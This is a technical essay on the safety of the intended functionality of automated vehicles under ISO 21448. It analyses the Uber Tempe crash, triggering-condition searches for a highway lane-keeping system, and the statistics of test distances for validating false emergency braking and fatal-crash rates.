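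The one-second suppression might have looked like a safety measure, since it served the goal of not braking hard without cause. A careful reviewer could have noticed that it conflicted with the goal of braking for people. But ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe, so the reviewer would have had to raise the conflict unprompted.

Under ISO 21448, the problem should have surfaced by Clause 7. Clause 5 would already have required Uber's engineers to describe the function and its known limits, including how it treated pedestrians away from crosswalks. Clause 7 has separate sections on planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. An analyst working through them would have had reason to ask what happens when someone crosses mid-block, when the classifier reclassifies an object, and when the operator looks away.

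If the analysis had missed the problem, the tests of known scenarios under Clause 10 might have caught it. Uber already used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and its engineers could have tested the automated car with the same dummies. But a test using a dummy without a bicycle might have been falsely reassuring, because the software could have consistently classified the dummy as a pedestrian and predicted its path from its movement.

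The design was fixable. Uber ran the data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which could predict jaywalking and kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed. In this simulation, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the test itself, and because the software included other changes too, the test does not show which changes made the difference.

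### Unforeseen, or foreseen and left out?

The people involved already knew about jaywalking. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median next to the crash site had four signs telling pedestrians not to cross there and a brick pattern that looked like a path.

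The scenario was known in general terms. Uber's engineers also had the information to see that it could be hazardous, because the software's rules did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from crosswalks. That would put the scenario in Area 2.

Area 3 may still have contained a more specific version of the scenario, in which a person pushes a bicycle across the road and the software keeps changing how it classifies them, so it never accumulates enough history to predict their path. Engineers could know that people jaywalk and that the software discards its history, without realising what happens when the two coincide.

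The difference matters because engineers have to search for unforeseen scenarios, whereas if they have foreseen a scenario and left it out of the specification, someone has to either add it or decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and give reasons. Someone would still have had to make that decision after another 50,000 trips along the same road.

Uber could say that it had not ignored jaywalkers, because it relied on the operator to brake for them. This is a fair point about a system still in development, and the NTSB accepted that such systems have limitations. But it criticized Uber because the company "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of these limitations. The word "anticipated" implies that Uber mishandled a known problem.

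### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between intended and specified functionality. The gap arises when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions for a system are more diverse than its explicit specification. At Tempe, the people building the car presumably intended it not to hit anyone, but the rules they gave it did not cover every situation in which it could.

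ISO 21448 has no direct equivalent because its definitions equate the two, but it can still cover the consequences as insufficiencies of specification.

Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three sources. One is the complexity and unpredictability of the environment. A city contains too many kinds of people, vehicles and behaviour for anyone to specify completely. This explains relatively little about the Tempe crash, because the car was on an 18-kilometre loop that Uber had mapped in advance, and a pedestrian crossing the street is among the more predictable events in a city.

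The complexity of the system itself also helps explain the crash. The paper describes a classifier that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although the two frames look the same to a person. Uber's classifications were similarly unstable, and the harm came from how the classifier and the path predictor interacted.

The third source is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. A human driver who sees something moving across the road at night can slow down before working out what it is. Drivers do this without a written rule, so it is easy to forget that software needs one. Uber's software predicted an object's path based on how it classified the object, and had no good fallback when the classification was uncertain. The transfer also gives people new tasks, such as supervising a system instead of driving. The NTSB concluded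 from earlier research that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

Burton and colleagues list confining cars to well-mapped areas and using a safety driver during tests among the ways to reduce the gap. Uber did both, but jaywalkers could still cross the mapped route, and the safety driver was not watching the road.

The concept of an insufficient specification helps explain why nobody can write a complete specification for city driving, but it can make a particular omission seem more excusable than it was. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) argues that environments with unknown or even unknowable conditions inevitably lead to insufficient specifications. That may be true in general, but the developers could easily have written a rule for people who cross between junctions.

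### Does the term hide management decisions?

One can object that "insufficiency of specification" describes a document, when the real problem was how Uber made decisions. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

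Several of Uber's decisions had removed safeguards, but a list of triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies would not include those decisions. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Its test group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and the head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety management.

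Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, similarly criticise the SOTIF approach as limited to the technical performance of the system, and propose also analysing failures in management and regulation. They slightly overstate the limitation, since they acknowledge that ISO 21448 also covers specifications and foreseeable misuse. But the standard does not apply the same kind of analysis to a staffing decision as to a detector.

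A defender of the standard can answer that its terms describe causes and leave open who is responsible for them. Engineers can call the missing rule an insufficiency to identify what to fix, and anyone can still ask who left it out. *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) argues that when such harms are blameworthy, designers, manufacturers or regulators can be blamed. Burton and colleagues worry more that nobody will have had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame, but they add that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

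The defender can also point out that the process makes such decisions harder to overlook. If Uber had relied on the operator in its safety argument, it would have had to consider foreseeable misuse, and it already had evidence of that. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found from in-car videos that 18 operators had broken its ban on using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation, so the true number was probably higher. After reviewing those cases, an assessor could hardly have accepted a single unmonitored operator as sufficient protection.

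This defence is convincing only for a company that does the analysis seriously. The standard's requirements are abstract enough that a less careful firm could treat the risk as dealt with by writing that the operator will intervene. Arizona would not have checked, because it required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car.

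## A US government analysis of a highway driving system

Engineers can start looking for hazardous scenarios before they have a car to test. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published a worked example, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020). It applies the 2019 version of ISO 21448 to an automated car that keeps to the centre of its lane and changes lanes. Becker, Brewer and Yount interviewed industry experts but ran no simulations and tested no vehicle.

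The car has a generic Level 3 system called a "highway chauffeur". It drives on divided highways with clear lane markings at up to 80 mph (about 130 km/h), and the driver must take over when asked. It does not handle on-ramps, off-ramps or junctions. It has a forward camera, radars around the body, satellite positioning and maps, but no lidar. Nine algorithms process the data. One, the lane model, finds the lane boundaries in the camera data, and another tracks nearby vehicles. If the markings disappear, the car can follow the vehicle ahead or use landmarks such as guardrails until the markings return or the driver takes over.

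### Guide words and control actions

The procedure for finding hazards draws on two older methods. One is the hazard and operability study, in which analysts apply a fixed list of guide words, such as "late" or "reverse", to something the system is meant to do. For example, applying "reverse" to "steer towards the lane centre" gives "steer away from the lane centre". Working through the list leads analysts to consider deviations they might otherwise miss.

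System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. A system becomes hazardous when a controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one, which can happen even if every component works. This makes the method suitable for analyzing SOTIF as well as faults.

Becker and colleagues gave the system three control actions: adjusting its position in the lane, changing lanes, and asking the driver to take over. For each action, they listed the circumstances that affect whether it is safe. For a takeover request, the driver can be attentive, inattentive or in an unknown state, and the car can be well within its operational design domain, approaching the limit or at the limit, which makes nine combinations. The three actions have 25 combinations in total. Applying six guide words to each combination gives 150 questions about the system alone, and the analysts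 also treated the driver as a controller. One unsafe action they found was starting a lane change too late when there is an obstacle ahead.

The analysis identified four hazards: the car may leave its lane or the road, change lanes into an occupied space, get stuck between lanes, or interfere with a more important safety system such as emergency braking. An earlier study of lane centring under ISO 26262 had already found the first and last, but did not consider lane changes. As in the Tempe case, analyses under the two standards identify much the same hazards but different causes.

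The analysts then combined the hazards with road types to get 20 hazardous events, and checked whether each could injure someone and would be hard to control. All 20 met both conditions, partly because the analysts assumed that the driver would never intervene in time. The check therefore did not separate more serious events from less serious ones, which supports the complaint by Putze and colleagues that it is too coarse.

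### Searching from both ends

The analysts looked for causes in both directions that the 2019 standard suggests. In one, they started from a suspected weakness, the camera's limited field of view, which may cause it to miss a vehicle in the next lane. They then listed conditions that could expose this weakness, such as curves, wide lanes and merging lanes.

For the opposite direction, they compiled a catalogue of 210 road and traffic conditions from the 2019 standard, an existing classification of operational design domains, and the categories in the federal database of fatal crashes. The catalogue has 31 entries for lasting features of a region's roads, 45 for local features such as tunnels, 84 for temporary conditions of normal driving such as rain, and 50 for abnormal events such as a swerving trailer.

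The catalogue includes crosswind because it contributes to fatal crashes. That entry led the analysts to notice that a camera cannot detect wind, and they proposed that the car compare its planned path with its actual one. The entries on bad driving led them to notice that if the lane markings are missing and the car follows a swerving vehicle, it will swerve too.

The two searches produced 81 entries:

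| Source of the problem | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 10 | Something covers the lane markings |
| Radar | 6 | Water on the antenna weakens the signal |
| Satellite positioning and maps | 4 | The map is out of date |
| The nine algorithms | 35 | The tracker detects a truck's cab but not its flatbed trailer |
| The system as a whole | 4 | Worn tyres change how the car responds |
| Controls, alerts and driver monitoring | 12 | A passenger changes the screen and the driver loses the controls |
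| The driver | 10 | The driver is asleep when the system hands back control |

Becker and colleagues call all of these "triggering events", the 2019 term for triggering conditions. Many of them are not triggering conditions under the 2022 definitions. For example, "The vehicle position algorithm incorrectly determines the host vehicle position in the lane" describes an output insufficiency but not its cause. An appendix supplies many of the missing causes by matching the entries to conditions in the catalogue.

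### Skid marks mistaken for lane lines

One unsafe action in the analysis is steering away from the centre of the lane. The analysts found that this could happen if the lane model mistook skid marks for lane lines. The car would then centre itself between the wrong lines and could drift into the next lane.

The study proposes 126 measures. Three restrict where the system may operate, 107 improve the design, and 16 help the driver take over or prevent misuse. The main measure for skid marks requires the lane model to distinguish lane lines from tyre marks, shadows and other stray markings, but gives no method for achieving this. Many other measures have the same weakness, such as the requirement that the camera "operate in all weather conditions".

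A related measure requires the system to hand control to the driver if its false positives exceed a limit. But a car on the road cannot count false positives, because that requires the true positions of the lane lines. It can monitor the lane model's confidence, which helps only if confidence is low for the skid marks. Becker and colleagues also propose comparing the sensor data with the map, but ordinary satellite positioning is accurate only to within two to five metres, which can be more than the width of a US highway lane (about 3.7 metres).

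The study includes a formula that shows why confident errors matter. The remaining risk is acceptable if

P1 × [P2 × P3 + (1 − P2) × P4] ≤ F

where P1 is the probability of meeting a scenario that requires the driver to take over, and P2 is the probability that the system does not notice the problem. P3 and P4 are the probabilities that the driver fails to prevent harm without an alert and with one, and F is the highest acceptable risk. The formula assumes that these probabilities are independent.

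Suppose a driving system encounters misleading skid marks on one trip in 100,000 and fails to notice its mistake half the time. When it notices, it alerts the driver. If drivers fail to prevent harm in 90% of cases without an alert and 10% with one, harm occurs on one trip in 200,000, and nine-tenths of that risk comes from mistakes the system did not notice. These numbers are invented because the study has no data for any of the four probabilities.

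Engineers need a specific scenario to turn the skid-mark entry into a test. The appendix links the entry to six conditions that could directly cause the error, including stray markings, missing lane markings and dense foliage, which presumably matters because of its shadows. *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, by Rau, Becker and Brewer, describes how to combine such conditions. The method starts with a hazardous event, which determines the type of road, and then adds local features, temporary conditions and abnormal events. In one example, a car is using the shoulder of a highway as a lane. Snow hides the markings and sticks to the radars, so the car can't detect the guardrail either, and it drifts into the next lane.

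A skid-mark test built this way might put the car in the middle lane of a highway with worn lane markings and dark tyre marks that lead towards another vehicle alongside. Engineers could then vary the light, the angle of the marks and the amount of paint remaining. Becker and colleagues point out that the test must distinguish a car that confidently detects the correct lines from one that follows them by chance, so staying in the lane would not be enough to pass.

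### What an analysis on paper leaves open

The study shows that analysts can find many plausible problems early and with few resources, including combinations that a test driver might not meet for years, but it cannot measure how often any of them would happen. Many of the thresholds in the measures, including the time the driver gets to take over, are "TBD" because they depend on the design of a real system. The study suggests comparing a finished system with light vehicles on US highways, which have 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles, but it has no crash rate for its own system.

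The total of 81 is also a poor measure of how complete the search was, because it depends on how finely the analysts divide the entries. They count poor contrast between lane markings and the road as one entry, but show that they could split it into several, such as raised markers, short markings at roadworks, and a change from asphalt to concrete. The 2019 standard does not specify the right level of detail.

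An earlier version of the catalogue shows more clearly what such a search can miss. The list published by Rau and colleagues has 200 entries, none of them for skid marks or other stray markings, while the later list of 210 has one. Readers could not have told from the first list that this entry was missing, and the same is true of anything missing from the second. Most of the experts' advice on finding missed scenarios involved testing, which can also put a bound on how often they occur.

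Analysts can draw firmer conclusions about a more specific design. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, analysed the emergency braking of a mobile robot with four lidars. They took a simple scenario in which the robot approaches a stationary object, and added one condition at a time from a catalogue that grades rain, snow and fog by intensity. The robot brakes when its distance from the object falls to

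d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

where v is its speed, ρ its response time, a the most it could accelerate during that time, and b its braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a deceleration of 5 m/s², it brakes at about 40 metres.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues identify heavy rain as a triggering condition because it can make the braking distance longer than this. For example, if a wet road reduced the deceleration to 3 m/s², the robot would need about 46 metres to stop and would hit the object at roughly 21 km/h. Adding one condition at a time makes it clear which condition causes a problem, but it can miss problems caused by combinations, such as a wet road with fog that shortens the lidars' range.

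Recorded data can supply some of what an analysis done only on paper lacks. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) had experts name conditions that might impair a lidar system, then used recordings to estimate the effects of those conditions.

### Scenarios written by language models

Researchers now also use language models to produce scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and looks for edge cases, which are rare situations at the boundaries of the operational design domain. A language model receives the safety requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment, and writes a scenario as structured text. A second model criticises the scenario so the framework can refine it.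 A simulator runs the scenario and scores the outcome. When the framework finds an edge case, it generates similar scenarios, and it also tries new ones to explore more widely. It then groups the results to identify weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them.

In simulation, the framework found edge cases and hazards at a higher rate than the baseline methods. The scenarios consist of obstacles, waypoints and goals, so the result may not apply to a highway system whose problems depend on camera images. Hodge and colleagues also describe generators that start from crash reports, records of earlier failures, or a written operational design domain. The last produces scenarios for the CARLA driving simulator, but people may have to make corrections or compensate for objects the simulator lacks.

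Much of this output probably recombines known conditions. A model that can only place obstacles may arrange them in ways nobody has tried, but it cannot produce a wet radar antenna. New combinations are still useful, because an obstacle may be hazardous only when other obstacles are in particular places, just as the large road sign made the car brake only on the sharper bend. Unlike a catalogue, the simulation also shows how the system responds.

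A language model may also suggest conditions missing from a team's catalogue, since it was trained on far more text than the team could read. But a suggestion leads to a finding only if the simulator can represent the condition realistically. For example, if the simulated roads never have skid marks, no scenario will reveal that the lane model follows them.

A high rate of edge cases does not show that the search is complete either. A generator could get a high rate by producing many variations on the same weakness, although grouping the results should reveal this. A better test would be to withhold a known condition and see whether the generator produces it. Engineers could try this with the 200-entry catalogue and skid marks, but a model trained on public documents may have the longer list in its training data. They would need a condition that people discovered after the model's training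 ended.

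## False emergency braking and the test distance it demands

To show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3) is low enough, makers have to decide how far to drive their test cars. ISO's worked example, in Annex C of the 2022 standard, is automatic emergency braking that brakes without cause. The 2019 version had a similar example in an annex. Annex C is informative, so makers may use another method. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reconstruct the calculation and review ways to shorten the test. Some of them work for the supplier Continental, which funded the study and would save money if less test driving were needed.

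### From collision statistics to an acceptance criterion

In ISO's example, emergency braking may not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers take the human figure from traffic statistics:

B = M / N

Here M is the distance all vehicles drive in a year, N is the number of rear-end collisions in that year, and B is the average distance between collisions. Both M and N are uncertain, so ISO suggests using the upper bound for M and the lower bound for N. This gives the largest B and therefore the strictest requirement.

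Suppose vehicles in some country cover 700 billion km a year and have 1.4 million rear-end collisions. B is then 500,000 km. (These figures are made up, as are those in the other calculations below unless a source is named.) The acceptance criterion A is the highest acceptable rate of harm, which here is 1/B, or one collision per 500,000 km.

ISO allows the maker to adjust this number. A safety factor greater than 1 makes the criterion stricter. Another factor corrects for collisions in the statistics that happened because the driver in front braked for a good reason.

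The comparison is strict because it treats every false braking as if it caused a collision. However, the benchmark includes rear-end collisions that emergency braking could not have prevented, which makes the comparison more lenient. Betschinske and colleagues suggest a further factor to correct for these collisions.

They interpret the example as a positive risk balance, the principle that a system should prevent more harm than it causes. Under other principles listed in the standard, a maker can reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, show that the new system is at least as good as existing ones, or compare the added risk with the natural death rate of the healthiest age group. The choice of principle can greatly change the target. If the maker's previous model braked falsely only once in 2 million km, matching it would be four times as demanding as matching human drivers.

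### The distance to drive without one false braking

The maker next needs a validation target, which in this example is a distance that the test cars must drive without any false braking. Annex C assumes that false brakings follow a Poisson distribution, which means that two never happen at the same moment, the expected number is proportional to the distance driven, and one does not change the chance of another.

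Suppose a car's true rate of false braking is exactly A. Divide a drive of length τ into n short stretches. The chance of a false braking in each stretch is about Aτ/n, so the chance of completing the drive without one is about (1 − Aτ/n)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches e^(−Aτ). A car with a rate above A is even less likely to complete the drive without a false braking.

The maker chooses α, the highest acceptable chance that a car with an unacceptable rate passes by luck. Setting e^(−Aτ) equal to α gives the distance:

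τ = −ln(α) / A

In the standard, α stands for the confidence level instead, so the formula there has 1 − α in place of α.

If A is one per 500,000 km and α is 0.05, −ln(α) is about 3 and the required test distance is about 1.5 million km. A hundred cars each driving 500 km a day would cover that in a month, which is expensive but possible.

The test protects the public better than the maker, because it often fails cars that are better than required. A car with half the permitted rate of false braking will average 1.5 false brakings over this distance and pass only about 22% of the time. A car with a tenth of the permitted rate will pass 74% of the time, and to pass 95% of the time a car would need a rate about 58 times lower than permitted.

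The maker can make the test fairer to good cars by allowing some false brakings and driving further. The same Poisson calculation gives these results for α = 0.05:

| False brakings allowed | Distance | Chance that a car twice as good as required passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million km | 22% |
| 1 | 2.4 million km | 31% |
| 2 | 3.1 million km | 39% |
| 10 | 8.5 million km | 76% |

The maker has to choose in advance how many false brakings the test will allow. If it started with the shortest test and, after one false braking, continued to 2.4 million km, the distance for a test that allows one, the car would have two chances to pass. A car exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise the figure again. Betschinske and colleagues therefore say that a failed test may not be extended. Depending on how severe the false braking could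 have been, the maker must change the system and start a new test.

The Poisson assumption is also doubtful if the cars repeat their routes. A gantry that makes a car brake once will probably make it brake every time, so the events are not independent. If the cars drive a 500 km loop 3,000 times, they cover 1.5 million km but pass only one loop's worth of gantries. The weather and traffic will vary between laps, but engineers will learn almost nothing about gantries elsewhere. ISO requires the tests to cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently, and this matters as much as the distance.

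### How much confidence is enough

ISO 21448 does not set a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's example uses 67%, and that 99% would require 4.6 times the test distance. These figures don't quite match, since a factor of 4.6 corresponds to a starting level of about 63%. Either level is low, since even at 67% a car exactly at the limit would pass one test in three. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, that the car industry sometimes uses only 50% for vehicle components.

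If a car passes at 95% confidence, a car with an unacceptable false-braking rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the same test. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the car is good enough. If a maker tests a hundred designs that are all exactly at the limit, about five will pass, even though they are no better than the rest.

To calculate the probability that the car is good enough, the maker needs Bayesian statistics, which combine the test result with a prior, the distribution of what people believed about the rate before the test. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the required distance is the same 1.5 million km. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the distance to about 960,000 km. The choice of prior doesn't make the car safer, so a maker who chooses Jeffreys' prior should have a reason other than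 the shorter test. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the first prior until there is an accepted way to include knowledge from earlier vehicles.

### Counting only the false brakings that cause harm

Most false brakings hurt nobody, and Annex C shows how to take this into account:

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

R is the acceptable rate of false braking. P(E) is the probability that someone is exposed to harm when the car brakes, for example because another vehicle is close behind. P(C) is the probability that the people involved then cannot control the situation, and P(S) is the probability that the outcome is severe enough to count.

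Suppose another vehicle is close behind in half of all false brakings, its driver fails to avoid a collision in a fifth of those, and half of the collisions are severe enough to count as harm. One false braking in twenty then leads to harm, so the acceptable rate rises to one per 25,000 km and the test distance falls twentyfold to 75,000 km. A driver who covers 15,000 km a year could experience a false braking about every 20 months. Customers might not tolerate that, even though the car would meet the criterion.

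Putze and colleagues object that the formula leaves out some dependencies between its terms. P(S), for instance, should depend on how hard the car braked as well as on whether the driver behind could avoid hitting it. The formula also covers only one kind of hazardous behaviour. If the car can also cause rear-end collisions by stopping too abruptly for real obstacles, the two kinds of collision together have to stay below A.

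Their most serious objection is to the assumption that the three probabilities are known from field data, because these probabilities can depend on the system itself. Suppose a new detector mostly makes mistakes at overhead signs on busy motorways, where another vehicle is close behind 90% of the time instead of 50%. One false braking in eleven would then cause harm, and the test would have to cover 135,000 km. A maker who used the 50% figure and stopped at 75,000 km would have shown only that the rate of harm is below 1.8 times the acceptable rate.

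Putze and colleagues propose a more general formula that adds up the risk from every combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. It handles the dependencies correctly but assumes that harm arises only from combinations someone has identified, so it suits Area 2 better than Area 3. The formula in Annex C is cruder, but R includes every false braking, whatever triggered it.

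### Separating the trigger from the response

Another approach splits the rate of hazardous behaviour into how often a trigger occurs and how often the system responds badly to it. Annex C takes this idea from *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020), which uses an example about missed obstacles instead of false braking. A car drives along a straight road at constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. If it encounters less than one object per 100 km and misses fewer than one in 1,000, it will have less than one collision per 100,000 km.

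Each estimate has its own chance of being wrong, and the maker has to add these chances together, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence give a result at 95% confidence. This holds even if the errors in the two estimates are related. If the estimates come from independent data, each could have a 2.53% chance of error instead of 2.5%, which is a negligible gain.

Independence matters much more inside the perception system. A car approaching an object might have ten chances to detect it and miss it 10% of the time on each. If the errors were independent, the car would miss the object all ten times only once in 10 billion approaches. But whatever hides an object in one camera frame will usually hide it in the next. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a car that misses the object in the frame where detection is most likely also misses it in every other frame, so the probability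 of missing it all ten times is 10%.

The method could greatly reduce the driving needed. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider a target of one collision per million km at 90% confidence, for a car and road that are both twice as good as they need to be. They calculate that about 26,500 km of road data and 15,900 samples of the perception system's performance would usually be enough. Showing the same thing by driving alone would take 2.3 million km without a collision. However, the road in this example has only one object per 2,000 km, so a car would have to drive about 32 million km to meet 15,900 of them. The method therefore reduces driving only if engineers can place objects in front of the car themselves and those objects resemble the ones on real roads.

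Betschinske and colleagues describe a way to test for false braking by counting false collision predictions. The software often predicts a collision that would not have happened, but its decision logic usually delays braking long enough for the prediction to disappear. If at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking, a limit of one false braking per 500,000 km becomes a limit of one false prediction per 5,000 km, which takes far less driving to test.

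But the maker also has to show that the figure of one in 100 is right. At 97.5% confidence, this takes almost 370 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. If one false prediction occurs every 5,000 km, the cars would need to drive more than 1.8 million km, which is further than the original test. The proposed solution is to run the new software on recordings from older vehicles. This works only if the false predictions on the old recordings resemble those the new car will make, and nobody has established how to show that.

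### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce test driving. For each, they asked whether the reduction can be quantified, what could invalidate the result, what is still missing before makers can use the method, and whether it requires access to the system's internals. They stress that their ratings are subjective.

| Method | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
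|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the acceptance criterion | Allows for false brakings that cause no harm | The probabilities may depend on the system |
| Decomposing the hazardous behaviour | Measures a more frequent event that precedes it | Data from older systems may not apply |
| Using redundancy | Tests independent channels separately | The channels may share a weakness |
| Lowering the required certainty | Accepts a higher chance of passing a bad car | Weakens the evidence |
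| Sequential testing | Checks the results during the drive and stops when they are clear | Rarely shortens the shortest possible test |
| Bayesian statistics | Uses knowledge from earlier vehicles | No standard way to turn this knowledge into a prior |
| High-yield routes | Concentrates on roads where problems are likely | No proven way to correct for the choice of roads |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Depends on how engineers measure a near miss |
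| Virtual road tests | Replays old recordings through new software | Recordings may not fit new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Tests selected scenarios on a track or in simulation | No agreed measure of sufficient coverage |

They conclude that all ten have substantial shortcomings and that no alternative can fully replace road testing. The conclusion is more credible because it goes against the interest of the company that paid for the work.

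Some of the methods are ready to use but save less test distance than one might expect. In sequential testing, engineers compare the evidence that a car is good with the evidence that it is bad throughout the drive, using rules fixed in advance, so they can continue after a false braking without invalidating the test. But at 99% confidence, the shortest possible sequential test is shorter than the ordinary test only if they accept a more than 92% chance of failing a car that meets the stricter standard used for comparison.

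Redundancy can save much more, but only if the channels fail independently. Suppose a camera and a radar each mistake one sign in 1,000 for a vehicle, and the car brakes only when both report a vehicle. If the mistakes are independent, the car brakes for one sign in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's mistakes come from the same large metal signs, it brakes for at least one in 10,000. A maker who tested the sensors separately and multiplied their error rates would underestimate the rate of false braking by a factor of at least 100.

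High-yield routes and scenario-based tests have a different weakness, which matters particularly for Area 3, because engineers can only target triggers they already suspect. If they suspect that gantries cause false braking, they can choose roads with many gantries and correct for that choice by giving each event there less weight. But those roads may contain fewer unsuspected triggers than ordinary roads do. The safest way to reduce the test distance by selecting driving conditions is to leave out those in which the system is certain to be switched off.

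Extreme value analysis can estimate the rate of false braking without a list of triggers. Engineers measure how close the system came to braking falsely, fit a distribution to the closest cases and extrapolate. In studies of ordinary driving, this method predicted collision rates consistent with accident statistics and needed far less driving than a test that relies on observing no events. It should work well for errors that build up gradually, but it is less convincing for a detector that shows no response to a thousand signs and then classifies the next one as a lorry with full confidence, because there would be no near misses to extrapolate from.

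### Fatal crashes and higher automation

The test distance in the formula is inversely proportional to the acceptable rate of harm, so it becomes very large when that rate is very low. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 443 million km) without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

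This distance assumes that the fleet never has a fatal crash. If the fleet's true rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the 100 cars around 500 years. For reported crashes of any severity, the corresponding crash-free distance is only 1.6 million miles.

The benchmark also changes while the cars are driving. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give a rate of 1.20 for 2024 in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. At that rate, the required distance would fall from 275 to about 250 million miles.

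Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project. The project drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. So a company can eventually drive the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but only after putting its cars into service. The test is also valid only if nobody dies and the system stays the same throughout.

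More frequent events can be measured over much shorter distances. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference too large to be luck. Over the same distance, human drivers would cause an average of 0.6 deaths at the 2024 rate, so a record of no deaths would be very weak evidence that Waymo's death rate is lower.

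It would be hard to reduce the test distance for fatal crashes with the formula for exposure, controllability and severity, because an automated car can endanger people in many more ways than an emergency brake can, and each would need its own probabilities. These probabilities are also harder to estimate from existing data because the car chooses its own route, speed and following distance. A Level 4 car has no driver whose ability to control the situation could be measured.

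Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a document on the safety of automated driving, as suggesting that Level 3 systems need "a similar amount of real-world test driving" to current Level 2 systems. They point out that the method used for Level 2 would require an infeasible distance at higher levels. If a manufacturer drives only about as far as for a Level 2 system, most of the evidence about rare harm has to come from sources other than real-world test driving.

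### Evidence after a software update

Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that after a change to most modules of a driving system, the maker would in principle have to repeat the whole road test. A maker that updates its emergency braking every month would have to drive 50,000 km a day to finish each test before the next update.

In practice, makers record the sensor data during the drive and replay it through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues accept this as a substitute for a new road test if nothing but the software has changed and the maker has validated the replay. If the maker changes a sensor or mounts it somewhere else, the old recordings no longer match what the car's sensors would detect, and the maker must repeat the full test. Recordings also become less representative as traffic changes.

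Replay works better for false braking than for most hazards, because engineers only need to know whether the new software would have braked. It is harder to use for a system that steers all the time. If the new software would have moved the car half a metre to the left, the recording after that moment differs slightly from what the sensors would have recorded.

Reusing the same recordings also weakens the evidence. Suppose the first version brakes falsely three times in 1.5 million km. The engineers study the three recordings, correct the software and replay the whole drive, this time without a false braking. They have not passed the test, because they designed the new version to handle these cases. It may still brake just as often for other signs that are not in the recordings. For the 95% confidence they planned, they need recordings that they did not use to correct the software.

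### A limit on the total, without a list

If a car passes a properly run test of 1.5 million km, the maker has good evidence that it brakes falsely less than once per 500,000 km. This limit covers all causes combined, including any that nobody has imagined, which a catalogue of triggering conditions cannot do. But it limits only the average rate. A car that brakes falsely at one common type of sign can have the same rate as one that does so at a thousand rare types, although the first would be much easier to fix.

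The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of a robotaxi service in San Francisco whose cars first drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars spent more time in dense areas, and the crash rate expected of human drivers on the same roads rose to over 30% above the county average. Comparing the cars with the county average would have made them look too safe before the launch and too dangerous after it. Similarly, 1.5 million km of driving in Arizona would be weak evidence about false braking in snow.

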